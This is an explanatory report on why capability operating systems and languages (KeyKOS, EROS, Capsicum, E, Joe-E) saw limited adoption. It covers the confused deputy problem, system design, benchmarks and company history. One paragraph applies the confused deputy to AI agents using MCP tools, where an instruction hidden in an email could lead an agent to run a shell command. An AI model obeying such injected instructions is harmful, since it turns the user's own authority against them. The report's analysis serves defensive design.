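# Why capability operating systems and languages saw limited adoption, from KeyKOS to CHERI

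## What is a capability, and what would count as adoption?

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the authority to use it. A program can use a file only if it holds a capability to that file, no matter whose account it runs under or which file names it contains. The weblog Habitat Chronicles (2017) tentatively traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Since the 1970s, engineers have built capabilities into operating systems (KeyKOS, EROS, and Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia), programming languages (E and the Java subset Joe-E), the Unix extension Capsicum, and the CHERI processor designs.

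Capability system designers promised tighter security than mainstream computers offer, but most of their systems stayed in research, niches or pilot projects. The reasons matter again because developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, now face the same decision about how to grant authority.

### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about eleven years after the event, and called it "nearly true" because he had changed inessential details.

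Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. Its compiler was in a directory called SYSX, along with (SYSX)STAT, where the compiler recorded which language features programmers used, and (SYSX)BILL, which held the company's billing information. A user started the compiler by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output.

The compiler had authority from two places. It ran with the authority of the user who started it, so it could write wherever that user could. Tymshare had also given it a "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory so that it could update (SYSX)STAT. A mailing-list post titled *Do capabilities work?* describes the same privilege on a system called the 940, where it covered reading as well as writing. Nobody at Tymshare meant the compiler to touch the billing file, but the license applied to the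 whole directory.

Some user then learned the name (SYSX)BILL and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and requested permission to write. The user had no right to the billing file, but the compiler did through its license, so the operating system opened it. The compiler's debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing information.

The permission check worked as Tymshare had designed it. It compared the file name with all of the compiler's permissions, but the request did not record that the name came from the user and the authority came from Tymshare.

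Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but then the programmers would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. On his account, the code was correct until Tymshare granted the license, which made it wrong even though nobody had changed it.

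A narrower license would not have been enough either. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to (SYSX)STAT, a user could still have ruined the statistics by naming that file as the debugging file, as Hardy notes in an aside. The compiler had too much authority, but it also had no way to specify which authority to use for which job.

Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing between its own license and its user's authority before opening a file. This would have prevented the accident. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had kinds of authority that did not concern files. The rule for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote it down, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

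With capabilities, the compiler would have held two references. Tymshare would have given it a capability to the statistics file when installing it, and each user would have given it a capability to the place where the debugging output should go. The compiler would have used the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who wanted to overwrite the billing file would have had to give the compiler a capability to that file, which the user did not have. The operating system would not have needed to look up a name or check a list of permissions, because a capability itself grants access to the file it refers to.

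Hardy's title has become the name of the general problem. A confused deputy is a program that can be led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue that capabilities only partly solve this problem. In the common form of the attack, a user names a resource that is off limits, which is impossible if naming a resource requires holding a capability to it. But a program that holds many capabilities and tries each one until something works can end up as confused as Hardy's compiler. Programmers still have to keep track of what each capability is for.

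### Ambient authority and the object-capability model

The authority that the compiler used without choosing it is an example of ambient authority, which a program has because of the account it runs under, without anyone handing it a reference to the resource. (Tymshare's license was attached to the program file instead of the account, but it worked the same way.) Miller's dissertation on the language E, *Robust Composition* (2006), illustrates the idea with a game of Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps write a score to a file. On a conventional system it can also search the user's email and delete any file the user can delete. An attacker who exploits a bug in the game can do all of this too.

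Mainstream systems typically control access with lists. Each file has a list of the accounts that may read or write it, and the operating system checks this list against the account a program runs under. Miller and colleagues dispute the view, often taught to students, that access lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same table, one by file and the other by user. Under access lists, a program names a file through a shared set of names, separately from its permission to use the file, and Hardy's user exploited that separation. Access lists also work best with a fairly stable set of accounts, so in practice all of a user's programs are treated the same, whereas a capability system can give each running copy of a program its own authority.

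The object-capability model is the rule that a program can affect only those objects to which it holds a reference. It can obtain a reference in three ways:

- by creation, when it makes the object itself;
- by endowment, when whoever creates the program equips it with the reference from the start;
- by transfer, when another program passes the reference to it. The sender must already hold references to both the recipient and the object.

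Miller also includes any references that exist when the system first starts. Under these rules, two groups of objects with no reference between them can never come into contact, because no object can introduce them. An engineer can therefore trace references to work out the most damage a program could do, without reading its code.

This reasoning depends on restrictions that C++ and Java, as they stand, do not impose. C++ lets a programmer turn an integer into a pointer, which amounts to forging a reference. Java has global variables that any part of a program can change, so two objects can interact through them even if neither holds a reference to the other.

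Attenuation means passing on a capability with fewer rights than one's own. For example, a program that can read and write a directory might create a forwarding object that accepts only read requests for one file, and pass on this forwarder instead of the directory. The recipient cannot bypass the forwarder because it has no reference to the directory or the file. If the program keeps a way to disable the forwarder, it can later revoke access for the recipient and everyone to whom the recipient passed it. Redell described this method of revocation in 1974, but researchers kept repeating that capability systems could not revoke access or stop authority from spreading. According to Miller and colleagues, people cited both claims as reasons not to adopt capabilities.

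Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's story of the confused deputy to AI agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent connected to a mail server, a database and a command shell has the authority of all three at once, so an instruction hidden in an email could lead it to run a shell command. Semgrep sells security software and the article proposes its own capability scheme, but its description of the hazard follows directly from the definition of a confused deputy.

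### Unix programs, file descriptors and a confusing name

Most Unix software relies on POSIX, the standard Unix programming interface. IEEE's *Portable Operating System Interface for Computer Environments* (1988) defined how applications access input and output, the file system and process management, and The Open Group (2024) publishes a recent edition. A POSIX program opens a file by passing a path name, a text string, to open(). The kernel looks up the string in a set of names that programs share and checks the calling process's user and group against the file's permissions. The program presents no credential for that particular file, so ambient authority is part of the interface. A program that may be asked to open any of its user's files therefore needs permission to open all of them.

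Unix also contains the alternative, as Miller shows with two commands for copying a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) passes two strings to cp, which opens the files itself. To do that, cp needs the right to read or write any file the user could name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes the open files to cat, so cat needs access only to those two files. Unix still runs both commands with all of the user's authority.

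The shell passes file descriptors to cat. A file descriptor is the number a Unix process uses to refer to a file or connection it has already opened. The kernel keeps a separate descriptor table for each process, so a process gains nothing by making up a number, and one process can pass a descriptor to another. A descriptor designates the file and carries the right to use it, which is most of what a capability does. *A Taste of Capsicum*, a paper on the Unix extension Capsicum, builds on this resemblance and lists what is missing. A descriptor confers very broad rights. For example, a process that opened a file only for reading can still use the descriptor to change the file's permissions. Miller and colleagues add that the channels over which processes exchange descriptors depend on access lists. An ordinary process that holds a few descriptors can also still call open() on everything else.

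A system that offers capabilities alongside ordinary ambient authority is a hybrid. Hardy opposed hybrids, writing that they sometimes "suffered more from the combined disadvantages than benefitted from the combined advantages." He was not neutral, since he worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS was a pure capability system, but he had also seen rules accumulate at Tymshare. The Capsicum paper favors hybrids because they give programmers a way to start, changing one application at a time.

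Linux uses the word "capabilities" differently. According to the manual page *capabilities(7)*, since version 2.2 Linux has divided the privileges of the all-powerful superuser account, root, into units that administrators can switch on and off separately. CAP_CHOWN, for example, lets a program change the owner of any file on the system. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that the manual suggests it could be called "the new root". Dividing root's power is useful, but none of the units refers to a particular file or connection, and a program exercises them without selecting them. They are ambient authority in smaller pieces, so their presence on nearly every Linux machine is not evidence that capabilities in Hardy's sense have spread.

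### A scale for adoption

"Adopted" can mean anything from a working demonstration to use on a billion devices, so the scale below divides adoption into steps. It was devised for this report.

1. Research prototype: the system runs, and its makers or other researchers have tested it, but nobody outside research depends on it.
2. Shipped product: an organisation releases the system for use beyond research.
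3. On by default in a platform: people who install or buy the platform get the protection without asking for it.
4. Relied on by outside developers: programmers who do not work for the platform's maker write software against the capability interface, and that software would stop working or lose its protection without it.

A system need not take these steps in order. A company could use capabilities throughout the internals of a device that millions of people own without any outside developer ever handling one. The steps don't measure how many people use a system, so that needs a separate figure. A use counts only if capabilities limit what a program can reach, which excludes plain Unix descriptors.

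An operating system can ship a security mechanism that protects few people or none. Edge (2012), in *Capsicum*, reported that FreeBSD 9.0, a Unix system, included kernel support for Capsicum but no applications that used it.

Four main explanations for the limited spread need testing. The first is POSIX compatibility. Existing programs expect to open files by global name under the user's authority, and a system that takes this away cannot run them unchanged. The second is retrofitting, the work of changing existing software so that it runs under a capability system and benefits from it. *A Taste of Capsicum* calls this work nontrivial whatever the sandboxing method. The third is developer unfamiliarity. Few programmers have learned to think in capabilities, and Habitat Chronicles complained in 2017 that newcomers had no good basic introduction to read. The fourth is weak market incentives,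 meaning that software buyers and makers may gain too little from the added security to pay for it.

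## How did KeyKOS and EROS work, and why did neither find a market?

KeyKOS was a pure capability system sold to businesses. It could run software written for older operating systems, so POSIX compatibility should have been less of a problem for it than for most capability systems. Tymshare, the time-sharing company in Hardy's story, began building it in 1975 under the name GNOSIS. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, lists three requirements behind the project: more accurate accounting than any system then offered, uninterrupted 24-hour service, and enough security for customers who distrusted each other to share one machine. Jonathan Shapiro, one of the paper's authors, later led EROS, a rewrite of KeyKOS for PC hardware.

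### Keys, domains and a small kernel

In the KeyKOS papers, a capability is called a "key", and each key refers to an object. Programmers build most objects from two simple kinds, pages and nodes. A page holds 4,096 bytes of code or data, and a node has sixteen slots that each hold one key. A domain, the closest equivalent to a process in other systems, consists of a program, its memory and sixteen slots for the keys it can use. A domain can do only what its keys allow. It does not run under a user account, and the kernel does not handle file names.

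Programs cannot forge keys because KeyKOS stores keys separately from data. A program can read and write the bytes in its pages, but only the kernel can see the bits that make up a key. To use a key, the program gives the kernel a slot number, which works much like a Unix file descriptor.

The KeyKOS kernel was small. The version that Bomberger and colleagues describe had about 20,000 lines of C and fewer than 2,000 of assembly code, and could run in 100 kilobytes of memory. *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, reported in 1986 that the kernel of the time had 25,000 lines of assembly code, but that security also depended on another 25,000 lines outside it, including the programs that allocated storage and checked users' identities.

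Storage and processor time also came through keys. A space bank handed out pages and nodes, and anyone with a key to a bank could create a smaller bank and pass on a key to it. A department that bought a megabyte would get a key to a bank of 256 pages. Meters did the same for processor time. When a meter ran out, the domains that depended on it stopped, but they lost nothing and could continue once someone added time. This design applied attenuation to resources, and it suited a company that charged customers for what they used.

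### One request, step by step

Suppose a program needs some source code compiled. The compiler runs in its own domain, and the program holds a "start key" to it. Under the rules in *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1990), the request would go through these steps.

1. The program composes a message. A message can carry a number for the requested operation, up to 4,096 bytes of data, and four keys. The program might include a key for reading the source code, a key for writing the result, and a key to a space bank for working storage.
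2. The program selects the compiler's start key and issues a CALL. The kernel suspends the program and puts a "resume key" in the message's fourth key position. The resume key refers to the suspended program.
3. If the compiler's domain is busy, the caller waits in a queue. The kernel does not store the message in the meantime, so it never runs out of room for messages.
4. The compiler's domain receives the message and starts running. It gets the keys in the message and nothing else from the caller. It doesn't even learn who the caller is. Hardy suggests that a service like this should create a new domain for each job, which destroys itself when it finishes, so that several compilations can proceed at once.
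5. When the work is done, the new domain uses the resume key to reply. The kernel delivers the reply, lets the program continue, and cancels every copy of the resume key, so nobody can reply twice.

The caller supplies a key for the output, so it cannot send debugging output to a file it has no right to change, the way the user in Hardy's account did.

A service can still distinguish its clients. Each key carries an eight-bit number that the service chooses when it hands the key out, and the kernel delivers that number with every message sent through the key. For example, the service could accept only reads through keys numbered 1, and both reads and writes through keys numbered 2.

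This style of programming involves constant switching between domains, so the designers worked hard to make switching fast. Rajunas and colleagues put a switch at about 200 instructions on IBM's System/370 mainframes. Bomberger and colleagues later put passing a message at 90 instructions on the same type of machine.

### Saving the whole running system

KeyKOS has no separate file system. Programs use one large memory that survives power failures, and the kernel moves pages between main memory and disk without their involvement. Files, programs, half-finished calculations and keys are all stored in pages and nodes, so saving the pages and nodes preserves the state of the whole system.

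Every few minutes the kernel takes a checkpoint. It briefly stops all domains and finds the pages that have changed since the last checkpoint, without writing to disk. It then lets the domains continue while it copies the changed pages to a reserved area of the disk. Once the copy is complete, the kernel starts moving the pages to their permanent positions, and the next checkpoint goes to a second reserved area. A power failure at any point leaves at least one complete checkpoint.

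After a failure, every domain resumes from the last checkpoint, with its registers and memory as they were then. Bomberger and colleagues report that at the UNIFORUM trade show in 1990, Key Logic, the company that had taken over KeyKOS, unplugged its machine whenever visitors asked. Within 30 seconds of power returning, the screen was back with all its windows. They also say that several IBM 4341 mainframes ran for more than three years, through power failures, without a logical interruption of service. These are the vendor's own claims, but the trade-show demonstration would have been hard to fake.

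A database must not lose the last few minutes of transactions, so KeyKOS also let a program save a particular page immediately. Rajunas and colleagues wrote in 1986 that no commercial application used this feature yet.

Persistence also helped with security. If programs vanished at shutdown, the system would have to give each one its authority again at the next start, probably by looking up names in a configuration file. KeyKOS didn't have to do this, because programs survived a restart with their keys still in their slots.

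### Running a vendor's program on secret data

In *Questions about KeyKOS*, Schnabel (2019) asked a mailing list how the system had worked, and several people who had built it or its successors answered from memory. Bill Frantz, one of the original developers, described the problem that guided the team's design. One chemical company has a new, unpatented compound. Another has a program that analyses compounds, and is willing to sell the use of the program but not the program itself. The first company fears that the program will send data about its compound back to the second, and the second fears that the first will copy the program.

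KeyKOS solves this with a factory, an object that creates domains of one type. The vendor installs its program in a factory and gives the customer a key. The key lets the customer order a copy of the program in a new domain, but not look inside. The customer can send the domain messages and receive answers. Any change to the domain's contents requires the consent of both sides.

The customer still has to know whether the program can leak its data. Before ordering a copy, the customer passes the vendor's factory key to a factory of its own, which checks the keys that a new domain would start with. Some are harmless, such as a "sense key", which gives read-only access to a node and weakens any key fetched through it to read-only, so no data can get out through it. Any key that would let the program send data out is a "hole". Rajunas and colleagues give the example of a factory that contains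 a key to the vendor's space bank, which would let the program store copies of the customer's data in the vendor's storage. The check would find that key, and the factory would fail.

If the check finds no holes, the customer orders a domain and supplies its storage from the customer's own space bank. Nobody has to read the vendor's code, because the program can do only what its keys allow. The check is quick because keys are never mixed with data, so the factory can find them directly.

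Rajunas and colleagues note that, despite this protection, a program without any holes might still signal to an accomplice through timing, for instance by loading a shared page into memory so that the accomplice can read it faster. They argue that other activity on the machine would tend to drown out such signals, and that hiding the real clock from programs would close the channels, though no IBM product offered this. The check also does not show whether the vendor's program gives correct answers.

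### Hosting VM, MVS and UNIX

Tymshare's customers already had software, and KeyKOS could run much of it. Bomberger and colleagues report that it supported programs written for UNIX and for IBM's VM/370, EDX, RPS and, in part, MVS.

KeyKOS ran UNIX programs using keepers. Each domain can have a keeper, another domain that handles its errors. When a UNIX program makes a system call, the KeyKOS kernel does not recognise the request and treats it as an error. It stops the program and sends its registers to the keeper. The keeper works out which UNIX service the program requested, provides it using KeyKOS objects, and restarts the program, which runs as if it were on UNIX.

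One developer wrote KeyNIX, Key Logic's version of UNIX, in six months, using about 16,000 lines of C. Bomberger and colleagues call it 99% compatible with the UNIX that came with their Omron workstation. That figure seems generous, because KeyNIX had no networking and the developer left out system calls that the programs chosen to run on it didn't need. But Bomberger and colleagues did run a useful collection of UNIX software on this capability system, using copies of the original program files for the X Window System, compilers and shells.

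KeyNIX also had advantages over ordinary UNIX. Checkpoints preserved running UNIX programs through power failures. Each UNIX process had its own keeper, so if a process crashed its keeper, the other processes kept running. A company could run several operating systems on the same machine, separated by keys.

KeyNIX gave up control over individual programs. Every UNIX keeper holds a key to the root of the KeyNIX file system and opens files there by name on the program's behalf. A UNIX program on KeyNIX therefore works with ambient authority and can be a confused deputy, as on any other UNIX. KeyKOS could confine the whole UNIX system but did not separate two programs inside it unless someone rewrote them. According to Rajunas and colleagues, even KeyKOS's own developers did most of their programming in a conventional environment, CMS, which IBM supplied for interactive users of VM.

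### From Tymshare to Key Logic

Hardy joined Tymshare in October 1967, according to a Computer History Museum timeline (2016). Hardy and Bomberger et al. both report that KeyKOS began running production applications on an IBM 4341 in January 1983. According to the museum's *Tymshare, Inc*, a recession and changing markets led to the company's sale to McDonnell Douglas in 1984. Key Logic formed the next year to take over KeyKOS.

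Key Logic began rewriting the kernel in C in 1988. After ten staff-months it had a version running on an ARIX Corporation computer, and then set the project aside. It started again in July 1990 on a different processor, and by October it had a complete kernel running on the Omron workstation. The 1992 nanokernel paper gave Hardy's personal address for enquiries instead of the company's, which may mean Key Logic was no longer doing much business. Another company, Agorics, later licensed KeyKOS and its patents for its e-commerce products.

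Customers are much less well documented. Bomberger and colleagues name the mainframes that KeyKOS ran on but not the businesses that used them. Rajunas and colleagues mention commercial applications and recommend the system for transaction processing. The most informative evidence is Frantz's recollection in Schnabel's thread that customers used KeyKOS only for custom-built applications, each with an entire real or virtual machine to itself, and made little use of the meters.

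If he is right, the market had little need for what Tymshare had set out to build. A time-sharing company has to protect customers on the same machine from each other, but a customer with its own machine needs neither that protection nor fine-grained accounting. KeyKOS's production customers apparently wanted reliability and fast transactions. Capabilities made these easier to provide, but buyers could also look for them elsewhere. On the adoption scale, KeyKOS was a shipped product but never a platform, because few outside developers wrote software for it.

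Neither the Key Logic papers nor the recollections in the thread explain how the business ended. The company's choice of hardware may have played a part, since it spent scarce development time on a computer that could bring it few customers. It had moved from IBM mainframes to smaller computers, including the Omron, which Mark Miller, the designer of the language E, recalls as "a personal system that did not see much use". He also mentions a later version for Sun computers called GuardOS.

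### EROS and the charge that capabilities are slow

EROS kept the main ideas of KeyKOS: pages and nodes, checkpoints, space banks and confinement. It renamed domains as processes and factories as constructors. Shapiro's team also replaced the meters with simple priorities. They let programs keep capabilities in a separate area of memory, because sixteen capability slots were too few for programs in high-level languages. EROS ran on ordinary PCs, which made it easier to compare with a mainstream system.

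That comparison mattered because capability systems had a reputation for being slow. Every operation goes through a capability, and services run in separate processes, so critics expected a capability system to spend much of its time checking capabilities and switching between processes. Shapiro, Smith and Farber responded in 1999. They listed performance last among five design priorities, after security, availability, fault tolerance and the ability to evolve, and left the kernel's internal consistency checks switched on.

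They measured seven basic operations on a 400 MHz Pentium II with 192 megabytes of memory, first under Linux 2.2.5 and then under EROS. For page faults, which occur when a program touches memory that the system has not yet made available to it, they used an older Linux kernel because a temporary bug slowed the newer one. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Operation | Linux | EROS |
|---|---|---|
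| Simplest system call | 0.7 µs | 1.6 µs |
| Page fault | 67 µs | 3.67 µs |
| Growing a program's memory | 31.74 µs | 20.42 µs |
| Switching between processes | 1.26 µs | 1.19 µs |
| Creating a process | 1.92 ms | 0.664 ms |
| Sending a gigabyte through a pipe | 3.85 s | 3.56 s |
| Pipe latency | 8.34 µs | 5.66 µs |

EROS was faster than Linux on six of the seven benchmarks. It handled page faults about eighteen times as fast and created processes almost three times as fast, while context switching and pipe throughput were close. Linux was more than twice as fast on the simplest system call, probably because of how EROS handles requests. As Shapiro later explained in Schnabel's thread, the kernel has to look up a capability's type before it can tell what a request means. That lookup adds noticeable time to a call that does almost nothing else.

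The team also compared EROS with L4, a small kernel known for fast message passing. Passing a message took 640 cycles on EROS and 454 on L4. EROS was slower partly by design, because it saved all the registers to close a possible covert channel, while L4 saved most of them.

Key Logic had found a similar pattern when it compared KeyNIX with Mach 2.5, the system Omron supplied. KeyNIX ran at 40% of Mach's speed on the simplest system call and about a quarter of its speed on opening and closing a file. It was more than six times as fast at creating processes, and it took 4 seconds to write and reread a file in a test that took Mach 26. The file test favors KeyNIX because KeyKOS delays writing files to disk until the next checkpoint, but forcing a checkpoint during the test raised the time only to 4.4 seconds.

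Opening files was slow because the developer had put each file's record in its own domain, so looking up a name required repeated switches between domains. Bomberger and colleagues thought they could fix this by putting all of a file system's records in one domain. This would probably have worked, but it would also have reduced compartmentalisation. A capability system can be fast if its designers choose carefully where to divide programs, but each division adds overhead.

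So the measurements refute the claim that checking a capability on every operation makes a system slow. It is harder to judge whether complete applications would have run well, because the systems' own developers ran the tests and measured only single operations. Shapiro wrote in 2019 that there "really weren't enough user-level applications" on KeyKOS, EROS or its successor Coyotos to compare performance sensibly at that level.

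Two other performance problems appeared later, and neither came from checking capabilities. First, KeyKOS and EROS programs normally wait for a reply after sending a message, which suits a request to a compiler but not a stream of network traffic. EROS's network software needed extra processes just to wait for messages and wake other processes. The second problem arose on machines with several processors. According to Shapiro, Hardy's design in effect let only one processor work inside the kernel at a time, which is a severe limit for a system that enters the kernel so often. Bomberger and colleagues had called extending KeyKOS to such machines "straightforward", but fixing the problem in Coyotos meant reworking most of the internals.

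Poor performance probably wasn't why KeyKOS failed to find a market. Its makers claimed that it processed transactions faster than competing products on the same mainframes, and that people who used KeyNIX for editing and shell commands noticed no significant difference from Mach.

### CapROS and Coyotos

EROS led to two further systems. Charles Landau, another of the KeyKOS developers, continued the EROS code as CapROS. In February 2020 he wrote in Schnabel's thread that CapROS could run on real hardware, "but none that is currently available". He planned to move the source code to a modern storage system when he had time, and thought the move could take months. capOS's *Research*, a set of unsigned notes for a newer capability system, reports that CapROS had a partial compatibility layer for running some Linux device drivers. The notes are not very reliable, since they list 32 slots for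 KeyKOS nodes instead of 16 and describe CapROS as running on real PC hardware without mentioning Landau's qualification.

Shapiro moved on to Coyotos in the mid-2000s, partly because of the experience of The EROS Group. He says the company worked on commercial applications for KeyKOS and found that its design fitted modern programming languages badly. A program in a high-level language uses many references at once and passes them freely between functions, whereas a KeyKOS program has only sixteen slots for keys and must ask the kernel to move keys in and out of them. Coyotos let programs store capabilities in special pages within their ordinary memory layout. It also let a process receive a notification without waiting for it, and supported multiple processors.

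Shapiro and Jonathan Adams built working versions of Coyotos for 32-bit Intel PCs and for Coldfire, a processor family for embedded devices. Most of the design was implemented, but Coyotos never became a finished system for other people to use. The capOS notes say the same and attribute this to BitC, a language Shapiro designed so that programmers could prove their systems software correct, but never completed. According to Shapiro, the kernel was written in C, so BitC may explain why the larger plan stalled but not why the kernel did.

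In *Opinions sought* (August 2025), Shapiro asked fellow capability enthusiasts whether he should write a book about these systems. He was considering moving Coyotos to current Intel and ARM processors so that readers would have a system to run, but the work was only an idea at that point.

IBM Research had also shown interest. Shapiro, Smith and Farber ended their 1999 talk by announcing Cougar, a project that would draw on EROS and L4 to build a secure foundation for small devices and the servers behind them. Miller's 2019 list of KeyKOS's descendants leaves out Cougar but includes seL4, a kernel that adopted many of the same ideas and was more successful. EROS, CapROS and Coyotos all stayed at the research-prototype step of the adoption scale.

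### Persistence, missing software and a few people

Whole-system persistence made KeyKOS and its descendants unnecessarily strange. Bomberger and colleagues say that developers had to make "a fundamental shift in perspective" to understand it. Programmers also could no longer count on a restart to clear up a problem. Shapiro gives the example of a runaway process that the administrator's tools have too low a priority to stop. Rebooting an ordinary computer would end the process, but on a persistent system it comes back after the reboot with everything else.

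Persistence probably put off some developers who would have written new software for KeyKOS, but it is a weak explanation for the lack of a market. It was the feature that Key Logic showed off at trade shows, and production customers seem to have valued it. Programs inside a hosted UNIX benefited from it without changes. IBM's System/38 and its successor, the AS/400, also had persistent storage of this kind, as the 1999 EROS talk notes, and businesses bought them. Capsicum has no such persistence, yet it too started out without applications.

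There is better evidence for **missing drivers and applications** as an explanation. The KeyKOS applications that Frantz remembers were custom-built. Shapiro says none of these systems had enough applications even to judge its speed. Hardware also kept changing, and a small team had to adapt the kernel and its drivers each time. Key Logic saved effort on KeyNIX by reusing UNIX driver code with a thin layer around it, and CapROS tried something similar with Linux drivers. Even so, by 2020 CapROS could not run on any computer still on sale.

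KeyNIX, which ran UNIX programs on KeyKOS, is the best evidence against the simple version of the POSIX explanation, that capability systems fail because they can't run existing programs. A company that moved its UNIX software to KeyNIX gained protection from power failures and some crashes, but its programs were as exposed to each other as before. To get the security that distinguished KeyKOS, the company would have had to rewrite its programs for an interface that few programmers knew and hardly any other company used. A better compatibility layer would have made the move easier but would not have reduced the work of rewriting.

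The lack of applications could partly be an effect of commercial failure, since a system that sells well attracts applications. The order of events suggests that it was also a cause. KeyKOS already had paying customers in 1983 and a company devoted to it from 1985, yet Frantz recalls that its use never extended beyond custom work.

The rewriting was harder to sell because KeyKOS was unfamiliar. Newcomers complained about its vocabulary, but Rajunas and colleagues refused to adopt more standard terms, arguing that the concepts were different. They conceded that "domain creator creator" was an unfortunate name. UNIX developers were "shocked to appalled" by the huge number of processes in KeyNIX when Key Logic showed it to them.

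KeyKOS and its successors depended on a few people. Hardy designed KeyKOS at Tymshare and stayed with it at Key Logic. Landau worked on KeyKOS and then kept CapROS going, and Shapiro worked on KeyKOS, EROS and Coyotos. The University of Pennsylvania's collection of KeyKOS papers went offline around December 2016, and readers must now find copies elsewhere. In 2025 Shapiro was digitising tapes of his design discussions with Hardy, and suspected that nobody would write the history if he did not.

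This explains why the later systems fell behind current hardware, and why Landau's source code had to wait until he had time. It explains less about the 1980s, when KeyKOS had a company behind it, a team of developers and machines in production, but was still sold one custom application at a time.

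## What did E, Joe-E and their successors ask of programmers?

A capability language runs on an ordinary operating system, so its designers don't need the drivers that KeyKOS and CapROS lacked. They enforce the object-capability rule inside the program. Most modern languages are already close to following this rule. In Java, for example, a method that receives an object can use that object without knowing what its caller named it. Miller observes in his dissertation that turning such a language into a capability language mostly means removing things.

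### What a language has to remove

Four conditions have to hold.

1. The language is memory-safe, so a program cannot make up a reference or read another object's private data.
2. No global variable can change or lead to an object that can change.
3. No global function opens files or network connections.
4. Authority travels only as object references, starting with the ones that the program receives when it begins.

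Take a function that counts the words in a document. The Java below is simplified.

```java
// The function receives a name
int countWords(String path) { /* opens new File(path) */ }
String summary(String path) { return countWords(path) + " words"; }
void main(String[] args) { print(summary(args[0])); }

// The function receives one file
int countWords(File doc) { /* reads doc */ }
String summary(File doc) { return countWords(doc) + " words"; }
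void main(String[] args) { print(summary(new File(args[0]))); }
```

In the calling code, `summary` now takes a `File` instead of a `String`, and `main` rather than `countWords` turns the name into a file. If there were ten functions between `main` and `countWords`, a programmer would have to change ten signatures, but each change would be trivial.

The work grows if `countWords` also reads a list of words to ignore from a fixed place on the disk. In the first version, no caller has to change. In the second, `countWords` and every function on the call path from `main` need another parameter, and every call to any of them must supply it.

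*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) compares this to dependency injection, a common practice in which programmers hand a component its resources to make it easier to test. Many Java programmers had therefore already met the style, though not its use for security. But the style alone protects nothing in ordinary Java, because the new `countWords` can still call `new File()` on any path unless the language prevents it.

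### E and its event loops

E was a new language, so programmers had to learn its syntax and rethink both how simultaneous activities interact and how programs get access to resources. Miller and his colleagues began E at Electric Communities, which released it as open source when its business plans changed. An online community continued the work.

An E program consists of one or more "vats". A vat holds a set of objects, a queue of messages for them, and a single thread. The thread takes one message at a time and finishes running the code that responds to it before taking the next. No other vat can touch the vat's objects in the meantime. Programmers therefore don't need locks, so two activities can't get stuck waiting for each other's locks.

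Objects in the same vat can call each other in the usual way. Between vats, which may be on different machines, E allows only an "eventual send", written `<-`. The sender queues a message for the recipient and continues without waiting. It gets back a promise, an object that stands for the reply, and can attach code that runs when the reply arrives. It can also send further messages to the promise immediately, so a chain of requests to a distant machine does not need a separate round trip for each.

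Miller gives the example of a bank account that notifies a spreadsheet and other listeners whenever its balance changes. With ordinary calls, one listener might respond by starting another transfer, and the remaining listeners would then receive the two balances in the wrong order. With eventual sends, the account queues all its notifications before any listener reacts.

The programmer still has to think about what can happen between messages. If the spreadsheet is in another vat, reading the current balance and subscribing to future changes take two messages, and a deposit can arrive between them. Miller solves this by redesigning the account to send its current balance to each new subscriber.

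E also ruled out threads and coroutines. A recursive parser that needed input from a user could not pause to wait for it, so the programmer had to restructure the parser or give it its own vat. Miller thought the approach might not suit problems in which several processors make small, frequent changes to the same data.

Marc Stiegler, whom Miller calls E's "most creative and prolific user", led the development of three systems that showed the benefits of this approach, including CapDesk and Polaris. CapDesk was a graphical desktop for applications written in E. When a user double-clicked a file or chose it in a dialog box, CapDesk gave the application a reference to that file, so users granted access through actions they would have taken anyway. Polaris applied the idea to existing Windows XP programs. It ran Excel under a separate account with few rights and gave that account access to the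 spreadsheet the user had opened. It could not divide authority within Excel, so every macro still had all of Excel's access.

The third system, the DarpaBrowser, was a web browser that could draw pages with an untrusted plug-in. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed its security in 2002 and found many vulnerabilities. Miller called it a proof of concept and not yet a practical browser. As of 2006, nobody had integrated CapDesk with Polaris.

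E stayed at the research-prototype step of the adoption scale, although some of its ideas spread more widely. Miller mentions a report that more than 50 real-world applications used Twisted Python, a networking framework that borrowed from E. Python lets any code open files by name, so those applications did not get E's access control.

### Joe-E and the parts of Java it dropped

Joe-E's designers tried to avoid making programmers adopt a new language. Mettler and colleagues argue that programmers are reluctant to give up their experience and code in an existing language, and that extending a language breaks compatibility with its tools. They therefore defined Joe-E as a subset of Java. Every Joe-E program is a Java program with the same meaning, and the standard Java compiler and debuggers work on it. In an early summary, Mettler hoped Joe-E would remain "familiar to Java programmers everywhere".

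| What the designers removed or restricted | What code could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Native methods, written in languages such as C | Ignore Java's safety rules altogether |
| Global (static) fields that can change or lead to changeable objects | Affect objects without receiving a reference to them |
| Library calls that open files or connections by name | Use ambient authority |
| Reflection that bypasses `private` | Extract a reference hidden inside another object |
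| Exceptions that carry changeable objects | Leak a capability to a caller further up |
| Custom `finalize()` methods | Recover an object that its own constructor had rejected |
| Catching errors such as running out of memory, and `finally` clauses | Keep running and exploit an object left half-updated |

The restriction in the last row affects everyday code, since Java programmers routinely use `finally` to close files. A Joe-E programmer instead has to catch the exception, close the file and throw the exception again. Mettler and colleagues did not find this a serious problem in their own work, and thought one of the replacements was arguably better than the original.

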